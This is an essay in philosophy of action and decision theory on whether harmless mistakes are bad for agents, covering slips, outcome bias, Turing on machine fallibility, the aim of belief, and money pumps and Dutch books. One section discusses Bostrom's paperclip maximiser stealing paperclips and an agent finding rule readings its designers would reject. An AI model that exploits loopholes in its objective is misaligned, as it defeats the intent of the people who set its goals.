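# Whether mistakes are bad for agents that pursue goals

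## What counts as a mistake for an agent with a goal

A mistake is a belief, inference, choice or movement that falls short of some standard of correctness. A mistake that keeps an agent from its goal is bad for the agent. When a mistake leaves the goal just as well served, it is much less clear what the agent has lost, so the common assumption that mistakes are bad needs a reason. Whether mistakes are bad for an agent with a goal is a question in the philosophy of action and decision theory. It also matters to anyone who builds or judges artificial agents, because all such agents make errors and somebody has to decide which ones matter.

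A courier has to deliver a parcel to a house in Mill Lane by noon, but she misremembers the street as Mill Road. The town has no Mill Road, so she takes her usual route to that corner, recognises the house and hands over the parcel at ten to twelve. Her false belief made no difference to when the parcel arrived. Was it bad for her? If not, was it bad in some other way?

### Agents, goals, utility and policies

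An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. The courier and a chess program are both agents. An agent's goal is what its choices aim at, whether or not the agent has that goal in mind. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) treat even blood clotting as directed at a goal, because it can go wrong, as when a clot forms too late or where there is no wound.

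Decision theorists represent a goal as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that serve the goal better. If the courier cares only about the deadline, her function gives 1 to any delivery by noon and 0 to everything else. If she also cares how late she is, the number might drop by a tenth for every ten minutes after noon. The numbers represent what the agent's choices favour and by how much, not necessarily pleasure or satisfaction.

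A policy is a plan that specifies what the agent will do in each situation it might meet. "Take the bridge, unless it is up; then go round by the station" is a simple example. A good policy brings high utility on average over the situations the agent is likely to face. A mistake is harmless if it does not lower the agent's utility. The courier's mistake about the street name was harmless because she scored 1, the same as she would have with the right name.

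### Where mistakes come in

The wrong street name is a false belief. The courier can also reason badly from true beliefs, as when she knows that the even numbers are on the north side of the street and that the parcel is for number 14, but concludes that she should look on the south side. She makes a poor choice if she takes the bridge despite knowing that it is often up and that the station route takes the same time. She makes a slip if she decides on the station route but absent-mindedly turns towards the bridge out of habit. In that case her beliefs, reasoning and decision were all sound, and she went wrong only in carrying the decision out.

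Amaya argues in *Agency and Mistakes* that philosophers have tended to neglect slips because they look for the fault in an agent's beliefs and desires. His example is a person who decides in the morning to have a milkshake at lunch, leaves the office still thinking about work, and goes to the usual salad bar out of habit. There is nothing wrong with wanting a milkshake or with a habit of eating salad. Freud would have looked for a hidden motive, and the philosopher Roy Sorensen explains slips by "shallow" desires that conflict with a person's considered ones. Amaya replies that the habit explains the lunch at least as well, and that there is independent evidence for the habit. The dispute affects what counts as a mistake because, if every slip came from a concealed desire, the agent would in a sense be getting something it wanted, and it would be doubtful whether slips were mistakes by the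 agent's own standards.

Psychologists who study accidents use "mistake" more narrowly. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason calls an error a mistake when the plan was inadequate to its goal, and a slip or lapse when the plan was sound but attention or memory failed. A doctor who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip. A junior doctor who gives a kidney patient the ordinary dose, not knowing that such patients need an adjusted one, has made a mistake in Reason's sense. The US Institute of Medicine counted both as errors, according to *What do family physicians consider an error*. For agents in general, it is more convenient to treat "mistake" and "error" as synonyms, since a slip can set back a goal as easily as a bad plan can.

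### Mistakes, failures and bad luck

An agent fails when it does not reach its goal, and it can fail without making a mistake. For example, a courier with a perfect memory and a sensible route fails to deliver on time if a burst water main closes the road and delays them. A courier can also make a mistake and still deliver on time.

The most developed account of this difference comes from the philosophy of biology. In *Biological mistakes*, Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2026) propose that living things differ from the objects of physics in being able to make mistakes, whereas an electron never gets anything wrong. Their theory rests on a distinction between mistakes, which organisms make, and "mere failures", which happen to them. The dinosaurs made no mistake when the meteorite struck, but a hen makes one when she tries to hatch a golf ball, because sitting on the ball is something she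 does. It is a mistake even though hens cannot tell golf balls from eggs and so she could not have avoided it. Omissions can also be mistakes, such as when a deer does not cross the road in time.

On this account, mere failures include more than bad luck. An animal with a weak immune system that catches a disease has not made a mistake, but it has not exactly had bad luck either. Mistakes and mere failures can also occur together, since either can cause the other. Someone who makes the mistake of texting in the street may be hit by a car. Conversely, a falling rock may stun a walker, who then makes the mistake of staggering off a cliff.

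The same outcome can come about with or without a mistake. In *On the nature of mistakes in nature*, Austin, Oderberg and Hill (2025) compare a climber who dies on Everest because he skipped the training, packed the wrong gear and hired no guide with a well-prepared climber who dies in an avalanche that nobody could have predicted. Only the unprepared climber made a mistake.

Ordinary English draws a similar line between mistakes and accidents. In J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), a man sets out to shoot his own donkey. In one version, he fires at a donkey he thinks is his, but it is his neighbour's. In the other, he aims at the right donkey, but the animals move as he fires and he shoots his neighbour's. We would naturally say that he shot it by mistake in the first version and by accident in the second. Hansen and Chemla (2015), in *Linguistic experiments and ordinary language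 philosophy*, tested Austin's distinctions in formal experiments and found support for this one, but not for some others, such as the one between "intentionally" and "deliberately".

The harder cases are those where the agent acts sensibly and still ends up worse off. A gambler who cares only about money, and values every pound alike, can pay £10 for a ticket that returns £20 unless a fair die lands on six. The ticket is worth 5/6 × £20 on average, or about £16.67, so buying it brings an average gain of about £6.67. If she buys it and the die lands on six, she loses £10, but she chose correctly given what she knew. If the ticket instead paid only on a six, it would be worth about £3.33 on average, and paying £10 for it would be a mistake even if the die landed on six and she went home £10 richer.

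Suppose also that someone had loaded the die to land on six every time, and that she had no way to find out. Her belief that the die was fair was then false. Her decision to buy the original ticket was right given her information and wrong given the facts. We don't need to pick one of these verdicts as the true one, as long as we make clear which we mean.

People find it difficult to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to people, told them how each had turned out, and asked them to rate the thinking behind it. The raters understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, but they still gave higher ratings to decisions that had turned out well. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations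 of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 and found the same bias.

### Mistakes by which standard?

Amaya observes that people accused of a mistake commonly defend themselves in one of two ways. They may say "It was just bad luck", which denies that the result was their own doing, or "I did mean to do that", which denies that the action fell below any standard that applied to it. The second reply works because there are no mistakes without a standard. Austin and colleagues give the example of a person ambling through a forest with no destination, who cannot be lost no matter where he ends up.

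Several standards can apply to one act. A belief is mistaken if it is false, so "Mill Road" is wrong whatever happens to the parcel. An inference is mistaken if its logic is bad, even if the conclusion happens to be true. Conduct can also break a rule, such as an instruction to scan every parcel at the door. Finally, an act can be judged by the agent's own goal and, if somebody built or employs the agent, by that person's goal too.

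Something is often a mistake by one of these standards but not by another. *Reducing number entry errors* describes how a wrong figure may get into an expenses spreadsheet. The claimant may pick up the wrong receipts, hit the wrong key, or enter a false sum on purpose to claim more. The fraudulent figure is wrong as bookkeeping, but it isn't a mistake relative to the claimant's goal.

Research on mistakes in biology uses another standard. Oderberg and colleagues define a mistake as an action that threatens the correct function of an organism, one of its parts, or a group to which it belongs, in its environment. An action threatens function if it disrupts that function, or would do so unless something interrupted the causal chain. Correct function includes at least survival, health and reproduction. Austin and colleagues emphasise flourishing, by which they mean an organism's power to go on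 living in the way proper to its kind. On their account, a man who wants an unhealthy meal and eats it has made a mistake even though he got what he wanted, because the meal harms his later capacities. They conclude that no act is a mistake in itself. For example, jumping from a cliff and flapping is a mistake for a human being but ordinary behaviour for an eagle.

This has much to recommend it as a theory of organisms, but it makes it awkward to ask whether harmless mistakes are bad. If an act has to threaten the agent to be a mistake, then the courier, whose wrong street name threatened nothing, did not make one, and "harmless mistake" is close to a contradiction. The clause about broken chains helps only with near misses. Her error would count if a passer-by had corrected her when she was about to ride off to the wrong end of town. A definition that refers only to some stated standard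 leaves the question open. The courier's belief was false, so it was a mistake by the standard of truth, but whether it was bad for her remains to be argued.

### The agent's goal and the designer's goal

Oderberg and colleagues leave artefacts out of their theory and say that software and tools can make mistakes only by reference to the living thing that made or uses them. This is hard to dispute for a thermostat, but the case is less simple for an artificial agent that searches for actions to achieve an objective, because its objective may differ from the one its designers intended.

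Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, divide the errors of artificial moral agents into two groups. Instrumental mistakes concern means, as when the agent has its facts wrong or fails to foresee what its action will do. Mistakes of intention concern the agent's aims, or the limits within which it should pursue them. Their main example of a mistake of intention is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a machine with the goal of getting as many paperclips as possible into its collection. Even with flawless knowledge of the world, the machine may work out that stealing paperclips is the most efficient way to do this.

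Badea and Artus doubt that more careful wording would fix this. Following Wittgenstein, they hold that no rule contains the criteria for its own application, so a clever enough agent can always find a reading that the rule's author would reject. They call this the Interpretation Problem and give an example from sport. American football teams once discovered that they could link arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charge down the field. This "flying wedge" was legal and very effective. The game's authorities banned it because it was dangerous and dull, although the rules had never mentioned flair or skill.

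The paperclip thief has made a mistake by the standard of its designers' goal, but not by that of the goal it actually pursues. One could say that the designers made the mistake, in how they specified the goal. It is hard to see how an agent could be mistaken about its aims by its own standard unless it had some further aim to check them against. The courier might aim to finish her round early and find that this makes her careless with the parcels. Her target was a bad means of delivering parcels, so the supposed mistake about aims was a mistake about means.

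### Bad in itself, and bad for what it leads to

Something is instrumentally bad if all its badness comes from its effects, and intrinsically bad if it would be bad even without any effects. Missing a turning is instrumentally bad, while pain is the usual example of something intrinsically bad. One way to test whether a mistake is intrinsically bad is to imagine two outcomes that differ only in that one contains the mistake, and ask whether that one is worse.

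"Errors are not intrinsically bad", Reason writes, and he stresses that the harm they do depends heavily on circumstances. Someone who switches on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassed. At Chernobyl in 1986, an operator's slip that was psychologically no more remarkable was part of the chain of events that destroyed the reactor. Reason bases his claim on the grounds that people need errors to learn by trial and error, and that useful capacities such as habit also make people prone to error. These are reasons to think that errors can have good effects and causes, but they do not establish whether an outcome with an error is worse than one that is otherwise identical.

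Whether a mistake is bad for what it leads to, or bad in itself, also depends on the point of view. From the agent's, a mistake is bad for what it leads to if it lowers the agent's expected utility, and bad in itself only if the utility function assigns an outcome a lower number for containing it. Most couriers would value a punctual delivery equally whether they had the right or wrong street name in mind. A courier who prides herself on knowing every street in town would count the false belief as a loss even though the parcel came on time. Her employer may mind for a different reason if she has entered the wrong name in the firm's records.

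Some judgements of badness don't refer to anyone's goals. Oderberg, in *Life makes mistakes*, holds that a thing can be good or bad for an animal even if neither the animal nor anyone else values it. The claim that a false belief is bad in itself, whatever the believer wants, is of the same general kind. Even a complete list of the courier's preferences would not be enough to show whether it is true.

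## The argument that harmless mistakes are not bad

A courier had the wrong street name in mind but still delivered her parcel ten minutes early. If all she wanted was to deliver it by noon, there is a short argument that her mistake was not bad for her.

1. A goal gives an agent a reason to avoid a mistake only if the mistake hinders the goal.
2. Some mistakes hinder nothing that the agent aims at.
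3. So the agent's goal gives it no reason to avoid those mistakes.

Someone could accept this much and still think the mistakes are bad for the agent for other reasons. The argument needs a further premise to rule that out.

4. A mistake is bad for an agent only if the agent's goal gives it a reason to avoid the mistake.
5. So mistakes that hinder nothing are not bad for the agent.

Premise 1 is the hardest to attack, partly because it is a modest claim. Many philosophers now doubt that merely having a goal gives someone a reason to pursue the means to it. According to *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), a handout from a Harvard seminar, the more common view is that a person has a reason to raise their hand because they have a reason to ask a question, not merely because they want to ask one. This doubt does not undermine Premise 1, which is only about when a goal does not give a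 reason.

Most objections are to premise 2 or premise 4. One objection to premise 2 is that apparently harmless mistakes do harm an agent, because inconsistent choices expose it to a money pump (a series of trades that each seem acceptable but together leave it worse off) or because small errors add up. Another is that some agents want to be right for its own sake. The main objection to premise 4 is that a false belief is defective whatever its effects.

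The gambler who pays £10 for a ticket that wins only on a six has made a mistake even if she wins, so a mistake that did no damage may still have been worth avoiding. Premise 1 is therefore plausible only if a mistake counts as "hindering" a goal when it lowers the agent's expected utility, whatever happens afterwards. This makes premise 2 more demanding, because it now requires mistakes that do not lower expected utility.

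Many mistakes are harmless. The courier may believe that the town hall dates from 1870 when it dates from 1880, and no delivery will ever depend on it. A less trivial case comes from the mathematician Alan Turing's 1947 lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he was designing. To find the reciprocal of a number *a*, the machine starts from a guess *u* and repeatedly replaces it with *u* + *u*(1 − *au*). If *a* is 8 and the first guess is 0.1, the next values are 0.12, 0.1248 and 0.12499968, which approach the correct answer, 0.125. Each round squares the error, measured as 1 − *au*, so it falls from 0.2 to 0.04 to 0.0016.

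If the machine slips after the first round and stores 0.21 instead of 0.12, the following rounds correct this too, and the machine reaches about the same accuracy three rounds late. At the speeds Turing gave, the delay is a few hundredths of a second, which does not matter if the customer wants the answer by the end of the day. A slip to 0.3 would ruin the calculation, because the method works only while 1 − *au* lies between −1 and 1. Whether a slip of this kind is harmless depends on its size, and an engineer can work out the limit in advance.

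### Turing on infallibility and intelligence

At the end of the same lecture, Turing made a stronger claim in reply to people who thought mathematical logic had shown machines to be inferior to mathematicians.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic and mechanically checkable proofs contains a statement that can be neither proved nor refuted in it. A few years later, Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no machine can sort all the formulas of such a system into the provable and the unprovable. The reasoning is easier to follow if we replace formulas with computer programs and imagine a machine that is asked whether a program will ever stop when given its own text as input. The machine may answer yes, answer no, or keep working without answering, but it must never answer wrongly.

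We can now write a program, Contrary, that takes in the text of any program and passes this question to the machine. Contrary loops forever if the machine answers yes and stops if it answers no. Suppose we give Contrary its own text. If the machine answers that Contrary will stop, Contrary loops, and if it answers that Contrary won't stop, Contrary stops. Both answers are wrong, so a machine that is never wrong can't give either. Contrary therefore waits forever for an answer and never stops, so the correct answer was no. Anyone who knows that the machine is never wrong can work out this answer, even though the machine can't give it.

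The critics inferred that a mathematician can do something no machine can, since she would look for new methods until she settled the question. Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. It could give an occasional wrong answer instead of none, and mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques. People tend to overlook the mathematician's blunders and give her another chance, but they would probably show the machine no mercy. Turing concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and added that the theorems leave open how much intelligence a fallible machine might display.

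He wanted people to tolerate wrong answers to hard questions, not faulty arithmetic. Earlier in the lecture he had recommended that programs keep testing whether their figures satisfy known identities, and that the machine stop whenever a test fails.

The theorem rules out a machine that always answers and is never wrong, but a machine can avoid errors by sometimes staying silent. Turing's conclusion that an intelligent machine must make errors therefore also requires the assumption that a machine which sometimes stays silent is not intelligent. This assumption is doubtful. Contrary is a contrived program, and a machine that failed only on questions about programs like it could still be very clever. Nobody thought mathematicians stupid for working on Fermat's last theorem for hundreds of years without an answer, and Turing himself remarked in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical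 Theory*, that a machine which runs on indefinitely without a result is not so different from them.

A willingness to be wrong is also not worth much by itself. In the same talk, Turing mentioned a machine that makes every possible statement sooner or later. It would make true and false statements about equally often, and he called its verdicts "quite worthless".

Turing also makes an argument in the talk that does not depend on Gödel. He believed that a mathematician's liability to make mistakes is "an unavoidable corollary" of the power to hit on an entirely new method. His only evidence was what he called the well-known fact that the most reliable people do not usually find really new methods. That evidence is thin, but the idea has some merit. A new method has no record of success, so whoever tries it takes a risk that users of the old methods do not.

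However, the risk need not extend to what the mathematician finally asserts. Numerico's *The New Machine* quotes a 1940 letter in which Turing described finding a proof by "hitting on one and then checking up to see that it is right". A machine could likewise guess at proofs and print only those that pass a mechanical check, so that none of the many mistakes in its search would reach its output. Turing's second argument therefore supports tolerating errors during the search, at least in subjects where a reliable check exists.

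Many tasks don't allow such a check. The courier at a fork in the road cannot verify her route before she takes it, and if she waits until she is certain, she will miss her noon deadline. An agent in this position must either risk an error or do nothing, and which is better depends on its goal. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and no answer scores zero. Then the agent should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses only one point, the threshold falls to 50%.

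This is a different claim from premise 2, because a wrong answer that loses nine points is a harmful mistake. Where Turing's argument works, it supports a policy that allows some harmful mistakes because avoiding them all would serve the goal worse. An agent can have good reason to follow that policy and still have reason to regret each error that results.

### Two sums for Gauss

Turing returned to the subject in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, where Numerico finds a dilemma between a perfectly disciplined machine and one that has some initiative but might make mistakes. Some of the machines in the report learn by making random choices, which a trainer cancels with a "pain" signal or makes permanent with a "pleasure" signal. A machine that learns this way has to make some wrong choices, or the trainer would have nothing to correct.

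Turing used a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss to show that intelligence does not require infallibility. A teacher asks the young Gauss to add 15 + 18 + 21 and so on up to 54, and he immediately writes down 483. The numbers rise in equal steps, so the first and last add up to 69, as do the second and second last, and so on. The fourteen numbers form seven such pairs, and 7 × 69 = 483. Turing imagined a foolish teacher who objects that Gauss should have added 18 to 15 to get 33, then added 21, and so on. The teacher thinks Gauss has made a mistake, even though Gauss is obviously intelligent.

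The answer is right, though, and Gauss violated only a rule about method. If his goal was to find the sum, his mistake was harmless. Turing made a related point about machines in 1947. He conceded that a computer which departs from its instructions has "just made some mistake", but then imagined one that revises its own instructions and gets the desired results more efficiently. He compared it to a pupil who has learnt much from his master and added more by his own work.

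In Turing's second example, the teacher sets six sums. In each of the first five, the numbers rise in equal steps. The sixth is 23 + 34 + 45 and so on to 100, then 112, 122 and on to 199. Its numbers would rise in steps of 11 if the ninth were 111, but it is 112. Gauss does not notice. He multiplies 17, the number of terms, by 111, the average of the first and last, and writes down 1,887. The correct answer is 1,888. Turing called this a definite mistake that less intelligent children would probably not have made.

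Whether Gauss chose a bad method depends on how reliable the slower method is and on how often the teacher slips in an odd number. Suppose that each sum has seventeen numbers, that Gauss always applies his shortcut correctly, and that another child adds the numbers one at a time and gets each addition right 98% of the time. Her chance of getting all sixteen additions in a sum right is about 72%, so she can expect to get 4.3 of the six sums right. Gauss gets five and finishes much sooner. If she gets each addition right 99% of the time, her expected score rises to 5.1, slightly higher than his.

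Gauss had a third option, which was to check the list for equal steps and use the shortcut only where he found them. That would have given him all six. The error came from an intelligent method, but a few seconds' checking would have let him keep the method and avoid the error. The example establishes that intelligent agents can make mistakes that duller ones would not, but it doesn't establish that these mistakes are unavoidable.

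### Whether a false belief is defective whatever it costs

Suppose the courier's belief about Mill Road will never harm her, even on average. Many philosophers would still say there is something wrong with it, because beliefs are supposed to be true. Bernard Williams argued in *Deciding to Believe* (1973) that beliefs aim at truth, and that this is why nobody can believe things at will. If a person could take up a belief regardless of whether it was true, and knew this, she could not seriously regard it as a belief about how things are. David Velleman, in *On the Aim of Belief* (2000), used the same aim to distinguish believing from imagining. Someone who imagines that it is raining also treats the claim as true in a way, but only the believer does so in order to get the truth right. Ralph Wedgwood, in *The Aim of Belief* (2002), interpreted the aim as a norm that a belief is correct if and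 only if what the person believes is true.

If the aim of belief is automatically an aim of the believer, then every false belief hinders something the agent aims at, and premise 2 fails for beliefs. In *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003), Thomas Kelly denies that the believer automatically shares the aim of belief. According to the Harvard handout, he replies that one might as well argue that since I have a heart, and the aim of a heart is to pump blood, I have the aim of having a heart that pumps blood. Most people would be glad to have such a heart, but this does not follow merely from their having a heart.

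A norm that applies to beliefs whatever the believer wants would count against premise 4 but not premise 2. Kelly's main argument supports the existence of such norms. He opposes the view that it is rational to follow the evidence only because this serves a goal of having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. He has no such goal for many questions, such as whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed or whether Hubert Humphrey was an only child, and he would prefer not to have a true belief about the ending of a film he has not yet seen. He can still have evidence about any of these things, and if somebody gives away the ending, he has a reason to believe it.

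One could reply that trivial truths may help us find important ones. Kelly answers that in some cases they would serve no goal he actually has. He seems right, and if so, we can criticise a belief without referring to the believer's goals.

Whether a belief deserves this criticism is a separate question from whether it is bad for the person who holds it. Someone who fills in a wrong word in a crossword on a train and leaves the newspaper on the seat has made a mistake by the crossword's standard, but we would need to know more about her to say that anything bad had happened to her. In Kelly's film case, the correct belief spoils the evening. To refute premise 4, the defender of truth has to show that being incorrect is a way of being badly off, which does not follow from a norm of correctness alone.

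Stephen Grimm argues that this is difficult to supply for trivial beliefs. In his example, which the handout discusses, a person idly scans a desktop for specks of dust and concludes, on little more than a guess, that there are eighteen. If only truths that matter to us have value, it is hard to see why we should criticise the guess. If all truths have value, then the truth about the dust does too, which Grimm finds "deeply implausible". Ernest Sosa tries to avoid this problem by assessing beliefs as we might assess shots at a target, by how well they achieve the aim of the activity, without judging whether the activity is worthwhile. Grimm objects that when we call a belief unjustified, we also reproach the believer.

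Grimm explains the reproach by suggesting that other people might need the information. The handout responds that people are not obliged to keep a sheet of paper uncrumpled in case somebody wants it. Even if Grimm is right, the false belief would be bad because of its possible effects on others, but premise 4 concerns only what is bad for the agent.

Stich (1991) goes further than the argument about harmless mistakes requires, and denies that most of us have any reason to value true belief as such. In *The Fragmentation of Reason*, a summary of two chapters from his 1990 book of that name, he asks us to imagine a powerful genie who offers to change how our minds work so that we acquire more true beliefs and fewer false ones. He thinks most people would not find this especially tempting once they understood what truth is. On his account, a belief is a brain state, and it is true if our usual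 way of matching brain states to states of the world pairs it with something that is the case. But there are many other ways of matching them. The usual way pairs the belief that Thales drank water with Thales and H₂O. Another pairs it with Thales and either H₂O or XYZ, an imaginary, chemically different double of water. Stich calls a belief TRUE* if it is correct under one of these alternatives.

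Stich thinks that we use the customary scheme largely by historical accident, and that when people realise this they will see nothing intrinsically desirable in having true beliefs rather than TRUE* ones. This does not seem to follow, since a woman may love the town she grew up in while knowing that her parents could easily have settled in the next one. Miščević (1991) gives a simpler explanation, that people usually care whether a belief is true because they care about its subject. Someone who wants to know whether Mary loves him cares whether his belief that she does is true. This explains an interest in the truth about Mary, but gives no reason to care about the truth about specks of dust.

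Stich also argues that truth is not the best property for our beliefs to have, even as a means to other things. In his example, Harry believes that his flight leaves at nine, but it leaves at eight and crashes, so his mistake saves his life. Loewer (1993), in *The Value of Truth*, replies that the value of a means depends on what it is likely to lead to. Harry's false belief was unlikely to help him and did so only by luck.

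One could define a property that every true belief has except the one about the departure time, where the false belief has it instead. Harry would have done better with beliefs that had this property. But he could not have set out to acquire them unless he knew which flight would crash, and then true beliefs would have kept him off the plane anyway.

Loewer's positive case for truth uses a result about agents that update their credences by Bayes' theorem and choose the action with the highest expected utility. If such an agent can carry out an experiment before it decides, without using any resources, the experiment never has negative expected value for it, and has positive expected value whenever there is some chance that the result will change which action is best. Loewer, who also thinks that truth has intrinsic value, presents this as a reason to seek true beliefs about the decisions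 one faces, and it is a good one. The same result also supports premise 2. If no possible finding would change what the courier does, finding out has no expected value for her, and neither ignorance nor error on that point is expected to make her worse off.

### An agent that wants to be right

Some agents mind being wrong. A courier who prides herself on knowing every street might score 1 for a delivery by noon and lose 0.01 for each false belief she holds. If she delivers by noon but has one street name wrong, she scores 0.99, so premise 2 does not hold for her false beliefs. If her goal also penalised bad inferences and slips, none of her mistakes would be harmless. This is not an objection to premise 1, since her reason to avoid these mistakes comes from her goal.

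Such a goal is harder to specify than it looks. If the courier loses points for false beliefs and gains none for true ones, her safest policy is to believe only what she needs for her deliveries, which is the problem of the silent machine again. The usual remedy, which goes back to William James, is to give the agent two aims, to believe truths and to avoid falsehoods. But if the courier also gains 0.01 for each true belief, any belief that is more likely true than false is worth having, however trivial, and a hundred certain facts from an almanac are worth as much to her as delivering the parcel. She would need a further rule about which truths matter, and that rule would probably make some of her mistakes harmless again.

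An agent that wants to avoid mistakes must also decide which standard to meet, because it cannot in general avoid every mistake by every standard. Gauss, for example, could not satisfy both the teacher who insisted on adding the numbers in order and a teacher who insisted on the quickest method. A designer who wants an artificial agent to care about being right therefore has to say which mistakes count and how much each matters relative to the agent's other aims.

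### Mistakes that mark an achievement

Catherine Elgin thinks philosophers underrate mistakes. In the final chapter of *True Enough* (2017), she argues that some mistakes mark an achievement of understanding. Morales Carbonell, in *Mistakes as revealing and as manifestations of competence*, reconstructs her argument in three steps. Making a mistake about a topic requires having beliefs about it. Having a belief requires a network of other commitments that are reasonably acceptable and close enough to the truth. Having such a network is an achievement. To misremember Mill Lane as Mill Road, the courier has to know what streets are, that this town has one called Mill something, and that her parcel belongs there. A pigeon cannot make her mistake, and for similar reasons some philosophers treat the capacity for mistakes as a sign of agency.

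The argument is valid, but it makes achievement rather easy. The courier would have needed the same network of beliefs to get the name right, so a true belief would show her understanding equally well, and the error adds nothing to it. Morales Carbonell himself worries that if people acquire their networks without effort or responsibility, the standard for an achievement becomes extremely liberal. Elgin answers that an acceptable network requires responsible thinking.

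The argument is more convincing about what people can learn from mistakes. Morales Carbonell distinguishes policies that apply before an error is discovered, such as double-checking, from policies for repairing one's beliefs afterwards. The minimal repair is to drop the mistaken belief. A more thorough one is to drop everything that follows from it too, but this may discard beliefs that have other support. It is worse to add everything that follows from the belief being false, because someone who finds that she had a friend's birthday wrong would then have to accept that either the birthday is not on that date or the moon is made of cheese, and infinitely many similar claims. Morales Carbonell also advises people to learn what they can from a mistake before they discard it. If a proof fails at one step, for example, the steps that worked are evidence that the mathematician's general grasp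 of the subject is sound, and that she should not revise all of it.

Morales Carbonell extends Elgin's view to competence. A skilled archer has surely displayed her skill even if a gust of wind blows her arrow off course, though some philosophers hold that people display an ability only when they succeed. Morales Carbonell argues that an ability can matter to knowledge even if exercising it counts as neither success nor failure. For example, a person may complete one stage of a long calculation and pass on a wrong figure, or may try a method that proves inadequate and learn from its limits where to look for a better one.

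None of this makes the mistake itself good for the agent. The archer would rather have hit the target, and the mathematician would rather have had a proof. They benefit from finding out what went wrong, which people usually do because something conflicts with what they expected, such as an experiment that contradicts a prediction. Harmless mistakes seldom produce such a conflict. The courier found the house where she expected it, handed over the parcel and had no reason to look at the street sign, so she will probably still think the street is Mill Road the next time she has a delivery there.

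## Testing whether inconsistent choices harm an agent

The argument that harmless mistakes are not bad assumes that some mistakes do not hinder any of the agent's goals. Many decision theorists think inconsistency always does. If an agent's preferences conflict, or its credences violate the laws of probability, somebody can offer it deals that it finds acceptable individually but that together leave it worse off. This does not seem to depend on what the agent wants, so inconsistency would be bad for an agent whatever its goal.

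### Money pumps

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins with a dean who has three contracts for a new recruit. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The recruit prefers A to B because A is more prestigious and pays only slightly less, and she prefers B to C for the same reason. But she prefers C to A because C pays a lot more.

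Suppose she holds A and will pay $1 to swap to any contract she prefers. The dean offers her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She accepts each time, so after three swaps she holds A again with $3 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

No utility function fits these preferences, since A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A. We therefore cannot measure her loss in utility, as we could with the courier. She is still worse off, because she has the same contract and less money, and she wants money. The argument requires the agent to have something it can give up but would rather keep, such as money or time. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky borrows an example from Steve Omohundro, in which a person prefers being in Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time taking taxis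 between them.

### Dutch books

Inconsistent credences can lead to a sure loss too. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it will not. The agent will pay 60p for a ticket that returns £1 if it rains, and 50p for a ticket that returns £1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells the agent both tickets for £1.10. Exactly one of them pays out, so the agent gets back £1 and loses 10p whatever the weather.

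If the agent's two credences, *p* and *q*, add up to more than 1, it pays £(*p* + *q*) for the tickets and gets back £1, so it loses £(*p* + *q* − 1). If they add up to less than 1, the bookmaker buys the tickets instead. An agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.4 will sell him both for £0.90 and then owe him £1.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing. Bruno de Finetti later called credences "incoherent" if they expose a person to a Dutch book. He showed that any credences that violate the laws of probability are incoherent in this sense, as Konek explains in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*.

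The argument requires the agent to buy and sell bets at the same price, and to value a gain of £1 exactly as much as it minds a loss of £1. Yudkowsky admits that no sensible bookmaker would trade on these terms, partly because someone who wants to bet against you may know something you don't. He thinks the bets stand in for a longer argument in which the agent only has to prefer more of something to less.

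In one of his examples, an agent loses out even though nobody is trying to exploit it. Somebody offers the agent 1.1 apples in exchange for one apple, whether a coin lands heads, lands tails, or does anything else. If the agent's credences in these three outcomes add up to 0.9, and it values the offer by adding up its value in each outcome, it will value the offer at 0.99 apples and turn it down, although accepting was certain to gain it 0.1 apples.

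### When nobody is out to exploit the agent

Most agents never meet anyone like the dean. Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant, because whether someone's preferences are rational should not depend on the situation they happen to be in. He only needs a money pump to be possible, and he says explicitly that he does not aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects.

That is a reasonable way to test whether preferences are rational, but it doesn't measure how much harm they do. If the recruit has a one in a thousand chance of meeting a dean who would take $3 from her, her expected loss is three tenths of a cent, so she might reasonably spend no time putting her preferences in order.

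Yudkowsky's hospital example is better evidence of harm. Robert, an administrator, has $100 million to spend and cares only about how many lives he saves. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down ten dialysis machines, he saves one life with money that could have saved thirty. He has valued a life at $1 million or more in one decision and at less than about $33,000 in the other. To save as many lives as possible, he has to act as if he put a single price on a life, apart from some deviation when an option costs more than he has left.

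Nobody tricked Robert, and he could easily make this mistake every year. However, the example works because he has a definite goal, which his choices serve badly. Yudkowsky tries to relax this assumption. If Robert values children more than old people, he must still trade off their lives at a consistent rate. Otherwise, he could rearrange his spending to save more people in one group without saving fewer in the other. This argument assumes that he wants to save more lives in each group, but not that he has already decided how much each group matters.

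### Foresight and planning

The recruit fell for the dean's scheme because she treated each swap as if it were the last. Suppose instead that she knows about all three offers in advance. She can see that she would accept the third, since she prefers A to B. Accepting the second would therefore leave her with A and $3 less, while refusing it would leave her with C and $1 less. She prefers C to A, so she will refuse the second offer. Knowing this, she accepts only the first. The dean has not exploited her, because she has paid $1 for a contract she prefers to the one she had.

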